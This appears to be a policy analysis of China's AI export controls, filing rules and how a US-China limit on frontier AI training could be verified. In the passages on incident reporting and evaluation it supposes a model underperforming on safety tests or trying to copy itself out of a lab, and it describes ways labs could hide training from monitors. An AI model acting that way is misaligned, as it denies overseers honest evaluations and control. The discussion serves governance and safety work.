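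The draft list supports the second reading. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from its text, describe the three tests as alternatives. Training on important data is a separate item with exceptions, such as when that data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the company meets further conditions. The firm notes that a model covered by one of these exceptions may still need a licence because of its computing, size or ranking. ChinaTalk (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft.

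The hypothetical rule's computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not yet have restricted any released Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of 20 October, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test already applies to four Chinese models, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The reason the two tests give such different results is that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of themselves at a time. By the usual naming convention, the Alibaba model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb estimates training computing as

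FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text.

To reach 10^26 FLOP, the Alibaba model would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would reach it after about 7 trillion. Developers have typically reported training sets in the tens of trillions of tokens, so the Alibaba model could easily exceed the size threshold while remaining far below the computing threshold.

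An agreement that relied on FLOP alone might therefore miss powerful Chinese models. But ChinaTalk points out that a size test is easier to avoid, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and could keep it just below 2 trillion.

The ranking test is the loosest. It can draw on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body. A modest model could qualify because it was cheap and popular. Colville gives the example of DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer supports a model that ranked first for use on the platform OpenRouter, and the draft covers techniques for running listed models faster.

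A ranking would also work badly as an international limit because a top ten always contains ten models, even if all of them are harmless or all of them are dangerous. A competitor's release could move a laboratory in or out of the rule without any change to the laboratory's own model. The FLOP figure has neither problem and is also familiar abroad. California's AI safety law uses the same threshold, as did a 2023 United States executive order.

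### Four ways to take a model abroad

The draft controls the transfer of technology out of China. In answers to reporters published on 16 October, MOFCOM explained how this would affect a company with a listed model.

The company needs no technology export licence if it keeps the model on servers in China and foreign customers use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to a model), because the customers receive answers and not the weights. It does need a licence to give a foreign customer the weights to run. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that this is true even if the company keeps the intellectual property, because the customer has gained the ability to use the technology.

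Putting the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad also counts as an export, but MOFCOM considers this less risky and would allow an automatic licence. Small versions that run on a phone or laptop would be exempt. The law firm warns that MOFCOM has not yet defined these versions in detail, so a company cannot rely on calling its product lightweight.

Open-weight releases would also get automatic licences. Technology that is already public, through an earlier release or an academic paper, would be exempt from the controls. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules are issued.

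Under existing State Council regulations, a company applies for an ordinary technology export licence in two stages. Commerce officials first review the application with science officials and have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the company receives a letter of intent and may begin serious negotiations with the buyer. After signing a contract, the company applies for the licence, and officials have another 15 working days to decide. This procedure is designed for exports with a buyer and a contract, which a laboratory that publishes its weights online does not have.

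Nobody yet knows how the automatic version will work. MOFCOM described it as *jibao jichu*, roughly "report and export at once". Colville found no established procedure for automatic licences for technology exports. China has used automatic licences for goods imports since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, but he points out that they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

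That power would be useful for an agreement on open weights, because MOFCOM could refuse to license a listed model until the laboratory produced an outside evaluation. This would not require a new definition of a powerful model or a new place for laboratories to apply. But MOFCOM would have to stop treating the licence as automatic. Refusals could also hurt Chinese laboratories, which have built much of their foreign following on open releases.

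Export controls apply too late, or not at all, to most of what the hypothetical rule would limit. A laboratory in Shanghai could train a model past 10^26 FLOP, use it for its own research and sell answers to customers around the world through an API without a MOFCOM licence. It could also develop the malicious-code technology on the list of bans without breaching the export rule, as long as the technology stayed in China. Other laws might punish the company for using it in an attack.

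### Registration in the meantime

MOFCOM began collecting information before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on the ministry's online system before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This also applies to exports that were already under way on that date. A company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. MOFCOM can add cases by notice.

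The rule on foreign ownership could also help enforce an AI agreement, because a laboratory might otherwise escape a Chinese limit by selling itself to a foreign company. ChinaTalk connects the rule with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. The Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, officials could treat a similar sale as a technology export.

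Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the main details they register are the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. These details do not include the training FLOP or safety test results, which a treaty inspector would also want.

It is still uncertain which activities companies have to register, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a review of the package by the law firm Akin. Publishing weights is not one of the listed cases, though the form has a space for exports without a contract. DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently registered as a precaution. A social media account run by the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing,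 according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Two leading laboratories had therefore gone through the new procedure within six days, which suggests that the ministry can get well-known companies to comply, but also that nobody carried out a long safety evaluation in that time.

### Advice, standards and duties to report

Other Chinese documents deal more directly with dangerous AI, but most only give advice. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, is a general guide to risks and ways of reducing them. Its first version, in 2024, covered loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese fines must be based on a law, a regulation or a formal government rule, and the framework is none of these, so a laboratory that ignored it would face a penalty only if it also broke a binding rule.

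The safety benchmark of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a similar limitation. It is a set of tests for comparing models. To turn it into a limit, the government would have to specify which models must take the tests, who runs them, what result is unacceptable, and what a company must stop doing if its model gets such a result. Without such a rule, a bad score might embarrass a company but would not restrict what it is allowed to do.

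A mandatory national standard would be stronger, because China's Standardization Law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail to meet one. In 2026 the Standardization Administration of China ordered work on 29 such standards, including one on basic security requirements for AI agents (国家标准委's *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划* (2026)). The notice starts the drafting and consultation, so it does not yet bind anyone who makes agents. Even the finished standard might not cover a laboratory that built an agent only for its own staff, because the standard concerns agent applications and the law mainly prohibits supplying noncompliant products and services.

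China has binding rules on incidents as well as the September 2025 guidelines for generative AI. Under the CAC's general measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours.

These measures concern harm to networks, systems and data. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the duty to report would probably apply. It might not apply if a model deliberately did badly in a safety test to hide what it could do, or tried to copy itself out of a laboratory and failed. The parties to an international agreement would presumably want to hear about both, since they are warnings of something worse. China would need to define reportable incidents by what the model did as well as by the damage it caused.

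### Whether officials could widen the coverage by notice

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that these gaps may not last. The CAC turned a post-launch registration into a pre-launch review largely by changing its practice. MOFCOM then began requiring export registration for 40 technologies on the day it announced the requirement. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in any earlier revision of the catalogue. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law also lets MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict exports of technologies outside the catalogue. If an agreement limited exports of an unlisted model, Beijing could act within days.

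The draft also defines powerful models by computing and size, and it covers checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. A regulator could use these definitions in a domestic rule that imposes a different duty.

But an export notice cannot impose that duty, because the Foreign Trade Law covers what crosses the border, and a training run in Beijing for a Beijing company crosses no border. The CAC would also struggle to impose it, because its rules exempt internal use and it cannot create a licence itself. The State Council could create one, but this would be a larger step than the change in filing, because that change affected companies already offering services that the CAC regulated.

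Once the State Council had acted, the harder problem would be carrying out the evaluations. The CAC's reviewers have spent three years checking whether chatbots give acceptable answers, above all on politics. A chatbot that refuses to write malware will satisfy them, but it may still be able to write malware if someone removes its safety training, which anyone with the weights can try to do.

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators would need a version with fewer safeguards. They might build a realistic computer network, give the model a hacker's tools, let it attack many times and compare its success with that of human experts. They would also have to consider whether the model was performing below its full ability. This takes specialists, a secure place to work and the company's co-operation, none of which an official has when asking questions through a test account.

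MOFCOM's draft could begin to change this. Its items on malicious code and vulnerability discovery set numerical thresholds, so someone has to measure a system's success rate to determine whether the item covers it. At first, exporters will do most of this testing, and they have a reason to find that their products fall just below the threshold. MIIT's benchmark might give government testers more practice if they used it on full-strength models and had access to more than the public version.

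China has built this sort of skill before, though only after a failure. Within about a year of the CFC-11 scandal, the environment ministry had done much of the work of equipping its inspectors to test for the chemical. Evaluating AI would be harder, because CFC-11 has a fixed composition, while each new model may have abilities that earlier tests did not cover.

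## Whether a breach at a Chinese laboratory could be detected

The Chinese government could probably detect a breach of a training limit at its leading laboratories, because it can enter their data centres, demand their records and read their electricity meters, though no agency has that job yet. Other governments would also want to know whether Beijing had noticed a breach and let it pass, which is much harder to find out. They can see large data centres from space, but they can't tell what the chips inside are doing unless China lets them in.

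A Chinese inspector can start from a company's own documents and punish it for false ones, but a foreign inspector has to consider that the company and the government may be hiding a breach together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work even in that case. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking, but that a determined government could probably still get around the ones that use chips and sensors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare measures from eight proposals for AI agreements, and say that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

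### What a training run gives away

Foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 because the gas drifted across China's borders, but training a model releases nothing so distinctive. The chips give off heat, as they also do when running a model for customers, and a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can draw just as much power. However, a large training run needs thousands of chips working for weeks or months, which inspectors could look for.

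The number of chips determines how long they have. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP after

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

With 50,000 chips, the training run takes about 58 days, so inspectors who came every six months could miss it entirely. They would be sure to visit only if the run lasted at least six months.

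The calculation assumes that every chip works on this one run without interruption, at about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives figures for other chips too. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a top speed of about 6 × 10^14 operations a second, against 9.9 × 10^14 for the H100, so a laboratory using Huawei's chips would take longer. Other assumptions change the result even more:

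| Assumption | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips in one data centre | 289 days | 58 days |
| Ascend 910C chips at 40% of top speed | 482 days | 96 days |
| H100 chips at many small sites, with 40% of the work useful | 723 days | 145 days |
| H100 chips with algorithms that need a third of the computing | 96 days | 19 days |

The last row represents roughly one year of progress, since Rahman uses an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become three times as efficient each year. A laboratory in that position would need only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 a year earlier. It would not have broken the limit, so inspectors would have no breach to detect. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres.

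The row on small sites concerns distributed training, in which several sites train one model together. Laboratories usually train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before combining its results with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods often cut the exchanges by a factor of up to 500, which might make ordinary internet connections fast enough to link the sites.

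Rahman simulated a developer that used only sites too small to require registration under the strictest proposed rule. Only about 40 per cent of the work would be useful, so the hardware needed to match a 10^26 FLOP run in a single data centre would cost about US$3.8 billion. The small sites also could not hold a model large enough to benefit fully from that much computing, so the resulting model would be no better than one trained in a single data centre with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

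These figures are uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese laboratory might also do better by dividing its work between a few large data centres, each just below the size the rules covered. A licence would therefore have to count all the chips a company used for one model, wherever they were.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

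A register of AI chips would list who owns each chip, where it is, and when it changes hands or goes out of use. It would show who could carry out a forbidden training run, but not who had done so. Rahman considers chip tracking especially useful against distributed training, which uses computing power less efficiently and so needs more chips for the same result.

Beijing could order companies to register their chips and could check the entries against its own reviews of data-centre projects. Foreign governments have only partial records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It lists another 1.12 million as belonging to China without identifying the owners. A run on 50,000 chips would use less than 5 per cent of that 1.12 million, so even a correct national total would not show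 where the run was taking place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how US officials review applications to sell advanced chips to China. The licensing process gives the United States a record of the chips it licenses, but not of Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. In a social media post reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The post alone does not establish this. If he is right, the companies either obtained the chips illegally or used them in another country, and a register of lawful sales to China would miss both.

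A feature built into AI chips could also help confirm their location. A chip would respond to a coded signal from a server at a known location, and the delay would set an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner could block the response, but thousands of chips failing to respond would attract attention. This would work only if most AI chips had the feature, and China would have to accept it in its own chips.

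Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. At that size the building usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary commercial site. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. The 50,000-chip laboratory would be easy to see, while one with 10,000 chips would be at the limit of what satellites can find.

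The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and a government trying to hide a site could conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden facility with as many as 100,000 chips. But a breach by a commercial Chinese laboratory would more probably happen inside a known data centre.

### Electricity and cloud records

Electricity companies' records can show which customers use a lot of power around the clock. Beijing could obtain these records easily, but a foreign government would need the companies' co-operation. The records also reveal little about what a data centre is doing, and a laboratory could truthfully say that its chips were busy serving its own customers.

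A power meter inside the data centre reveals more. During training, thousands of chips usually compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter could spot this pattern when a company claimed to be running only inference (using a finished model to answer requests). The method caught most disguised runs within a day. The most successful disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. With that disguise, the 58-day run would take about 112 days, and the meter would collect evidence throughout.

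This result is encouraging, but the test covered only training hidden among inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had warned a few months earlier that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. A laboratory could also admit that it was training and lie about how much. Chinese officials could order the installation of the necessary meter, as they did at the plants that generate carbon tetrachloride, but foreign inspectors would need regular access to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

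Cloud companies already keep another useful record because they charge customers for time on their chips. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

however many chips share the work. A customer that rented this much from one provider would stand out in the accounts. Providers also record which chips a customer uses, how they are connected and how much data passes between them, and software can use this information to estimate whether the customer is training a model. A laboratory could make the pattern harder to recognise by spreading its work across several providers, or could rent through other companies.

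Beijing could require Chinese cloud companies to report very large customers. This would work less well for a group like Alibaba, which develops its own models and runs a cloud business, because the company under inspection would keep the records. Other governments would see the records only if China agreed to share them.

### Inspecting the training logs

A laboratory saves copies of a model during training, along with the code and data it used. An inspector could choose two of these copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matched the later copy. A match would help show that the laboratory had described the run honestly. Faking a convincing history for a large model would be expensive, though Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to recognise code and data designed to fool the check.

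A company could more easily leave a whole run out of its records. To find it, inspectors would have to add up the computing the company had declared and compare the total with what its chips could have done. A laboratory with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours a year, and a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 16 per cent of them. With 200,000 chips, the same run would take only 4 per cent. Broken chips, idle time and abandoned experiments could easily explain a gap of that size, so the largest laboratories would need to keep the most exact accounts.

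China could give its own inspectors access to the logs through a domestic rule. Foreign inspectors would need permission from both the government and the laboratory, which would worry about losing its model weights and trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small group of computers that both sides have secured, so inspectors could confirm the result without taking the model away.

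Devices that record network traffic could make the logs harder to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record what enters and leaves a group of AI chips, so that both sides could check the records later. The gateway is still only a design. Monitoring all the traffic between the chips would provide more information, but manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that connects them. Chips could also keep their own records, but each government would then have to trust the manufacturer. The United States is unlikely to trust Huawei's chips, and China is unlikely to trust Nvidia's.

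The strictest proposal, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids some of these problems. It would keep inspectors and other checks permanently in place at declared data centres. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident about how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off. Confirming that a chip is off is far easier than confirming what it is computing, but a company with paying customers could not accept a shutdown for long.

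### Whistle-blowers and other informants

Many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out some data-centre staff and suppliers. A secret training run would involve fewer people, but they would have the information an inspector needed.

The Environmental Investigation Agency learned about CFC-11 by posing as a customer to sellers who wanted its business. A laboratory hiding a training run has no reason to tell a stranger about it, so an employee would have to report it. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. If meetings were routine, an employee with something to report would not draw attention by asking for one.

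Beijing could set up such a programme, and it might work well against a laboratory that was deceiving the government. If officials had approved the breach, reporting it to them would achieve nothing, and an employee who told foreigners instead would take a serious personal risk. Foreign inspectors could interview staff only with China's consent. The company could also involve only a few people it trusted in the breach, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

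Intelligence agencies can look for violations without China's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. But a government that accused China based on secret intelligence might not be able to show other countries its evidence. The scientists who studied CFC-11 emissions, by contrast, published their measurements, so China's own researchers could examine and dispute them in public.

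### Tests of released models

Anyone can test a chatbot that is open to the public. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, foreign researchers can also count its parameters, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without the laboratory's help. For an agreement that limited dangerous capabilities in released models, such testing would be the closest equivalent to detecting banned CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air.

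Examining a released model would reveal much less about whether a laboratory had kept to a limit on training. Total training FLOP depends on both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and the weights show only the size. An unexpectedly capable model would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, but better algorithms could explain it as well as a breach could. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them different answers. The company could also keep its most powerful model for internal use and release a weaker one. Even an honest release comes only after the training run is over.

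### A few laboratories and many small adapters

Few Chinese companies build very large AI models, which makes regulators' work easier. ChinaTalk reports that only Moonshot AI, Baidu and Alibaba have released models above 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024, while DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Zhipu have models close to or above 1 trillion. That makes seven companies, compared with about 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals.

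Secret competitors would also find it harder to enter AI development than illegal CFC-11 production, which could be hidden behind a seafood workshop. At Rahman's price of US$25,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost US$250 million, not including the building or electricity. A regulator that watched the known laboratories and the biggest chip owners would probably miss very few of the largest training runs.

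Companies that adapt open-weight models are more like the small foam makers. They are numerous and need little equipment, and some may remove the original developer's safeguards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit this further training to 10^23 FLOP. At the assumed speed, 100 chips would reach that limit in 29 days, and they could run in a shipping container that satellites would not identify. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are mainly for operations with thousands of chips, so they would not reliably detect this either.

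The CAC's filing system would reveal only the companies that offered an adapted model to the public. Foam makers had to keep buying a chemical that production quotas could make scarce, whereas a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely, and it may have got them from a foreign developer. Controlling China's large laboratories would therefore do little to restrict models already in circulation.

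### Chinese laboratories on foreign servers

Chinese companies also train and run models on computers outside China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and that Chinese firms were using new data centres in Malaysia. According to Business Standard, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

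Suppose a Beijing laboratory rents 50,000 chips in Malaysia. China can order the laboratory to hand over its bills and logs, but Chinese inspectors cannot enter the data centre without Malaysia's permission. Malaysia can inspect the building, although it may know little about the customer's model. In this case a foreign government might discover a breach that Beijing had missed.

The United States has begun to require more information about such arrangements. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China. The rule also covers foreign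 subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. With some exceptions, suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is.

The threshold equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 750 of the older H100 or H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the assumed speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so any Chinese company that wanted to finish such a run in a reasonable time would be far above the threshold.

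Dividing the work between data centres should not get around the rule, because it adds together sites that share computing or workloads. But the supplier still has to know that the sites are linked and who the customer really is. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping the chips. The rule can also apply to chips already in use if a data centre later starts serving a large Chinese customer.

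These records would help to find a Chinese laboratory's overseas computing, but they identify only customers and amounts of computing capacity. A treaty inspector would also need to know how long the chips ran and what they trained. The rule does not cover data centres that use only Chinese chips without American technology. It also exempts computing used exclusively to recommend products or posts, so somebody would have to check any customer's claim to this exemption.

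The information goes to the US government, which adopted the rule to restrict China's access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese laboratories may respond by moving more work onto domestic chips, where the Chinese government could inspect it more easily but the US government would see less of it.

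Malaysia may collect more useful data. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Malaysian officials could use those figures to check whether the laboratory's 50,000 chips existed and were in use, and China could supply the training logs. An agreement would have to require the two governments to exchange this information and specify which one must act if the figures do not match.

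## Whether Beijing would enforce an international AI limit

Beijing would probably enforce an AI limit for as long as China's leaders thought the limit served them, and it could do so quickly. It is less clear whether Beijing would keep enforcing the limit if it put Chinese laboratories at a disadvantage to American ones. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may train or release, so there is little to enforce for now.

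### How enforcement rises and falls

Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024), her book on how China regulates its technology companies, that enforcement varies so much because agencies follow the top leadership. In her account, agencies leave an industry alone while the leaders want it to grow, and problems build up. Once the leaders signal displeasure, the agencies rush to punish companies. The crackdown then damages investment and jobs, and the leaders ease off.

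The CAC's treatment of the ride-hailing company Didi followed this course. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan (more than US$1 billion). By January 2023 the economy was weak, the leadership had promised to support internet platforms, and the CAC let Didi sign up new users again. The CAC has mostly responded to breaches of its AI rules with summonses and warnings.

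A licensing system can stop approving products and later resume without any change in the law, as China's video game licensing shows. A company needs a licence from the National Press and Publication Administration before it can sell a game in China. The agency issued no new licences between late July 2021 and April 2022, while the government was campaigning against children's gaming, and then resumed.

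In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that regulators have been lenient towards AI, and that the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal the state's support for the industry. The final rules on generative AI, from July 2023, were milder than the April draft. They added the exemption for organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, which is now the largest gap in the filing system's coverage. Zhang warns that this leniency could allow accidents before regulators catch up.

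On this account, the wording of an AI licence would matter less than the leaders' priorities in a given year. That is a serious problem for an agreement meant to last. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance each year that Beijing relaxed enforcement. The chance of ten years without a lapse would be

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent.

A short lapse in enforcement would also do more harm with AI than it did with CFCs. A year of illegal CFC-11 production added thousands of tonnes to a stock that had built up over decades. A laboratory that trained a forbidden model during a lax year would still have the model when enforcement resumed, and might already have published the weights.

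Zhang's account has a weakness as a forecast because it can explain both strict and lax enforcement after the event. It is more useful if one establishes beforehand what the leaders want. China delayed accepting treaty controls on methyl bromide, which its farmers needed, and generally kept to the quotas it did accept for licensed producers. Beijing may often avoid unwanted limits by declining to sign them, rather than by signing and then not enforcing them. If so, China would be more likely to enforce an AI limit it had agreed to than the history of Didi suggests, though it might agree to very little.

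### Whether Chinese officials worry about frontier AI

Matt Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders' priorities are changing. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) describes how concern about catastrophic risks spread from Chinese scientists into policy circles. The Communist Party's main economic meeting of July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

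Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, follows these developments in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. It also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, on a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The framework proposes thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese regulators could adopt the framework, though no laboratory has to follow it.

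Sheehan and Scott Singer, his colleague at Carnegie, argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident about its technology and economy, and loosens it when it fears falling behind. Sheehan does not claim that concern leads directly to enforcement. Their account is close to Zhang's but gives a clearer idea of what to watch. American chip controls might make Beijing less willing to restrain its laboratories, and a Chinese lead might make it more willing.

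Senior Chinese experts have recently resisted calls to slow AI development while supporting some regulation. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports on a Hong Kong forum held after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked AI strategy institute, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace but wanted mandatory incident reporting.

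Gao's exception is narrow, but it covers some of what an international limit might address. A cap on training compute would restrict AI progress in general, which he opposes. A rule against releasing a model that can copy itself would be easier to reconcile with his position. MOFCOM's draft export list already treats that ability as grounds for an export ban. This is better evidence of official concern than a speech, because the ban would cost exporters sales.

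### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued such talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which gives them a reason to reveal little.

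The first AI dialogue took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. It was held under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it.

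Xi and Donald Trump then met in Washington, and both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise they largely match. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

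Neither text restricts a company. It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

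In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a more practical step, saying that the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging test methods could help the CAC's reviewers, who have little practice in measuring dangerous capabilities, but it would not oblige either country to block a model that tested badly.

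### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the planned November round took place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, would advance the dialogue. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. When China's commerce ministry listed recent contacts on 19 November, it mentioned a video meeting on trade and a future meeting on agriculture, but no AI round, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*.

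In early December, Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at APEC. A meeting may still have taken place on 27 November, perhaps among lower-ranking officials, but neither government is known to have published any result from one, such as an agreed definition of an incident or a testing method.

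Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the understanding as a ban on launching major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

So far the evidence for this understanding comes almost entirely from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. In its account, China said only that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the understanding with one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions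 to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations.

"Human involvement" could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a precise rule would be weak evidence about Chinese licensing, because the People's Liberation Army does not file its weapons with the CAC, and Xi could order the army to comply without involving any civilian regulator.

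Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI on 19 November. Trump praised AI to APEC leaders but said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

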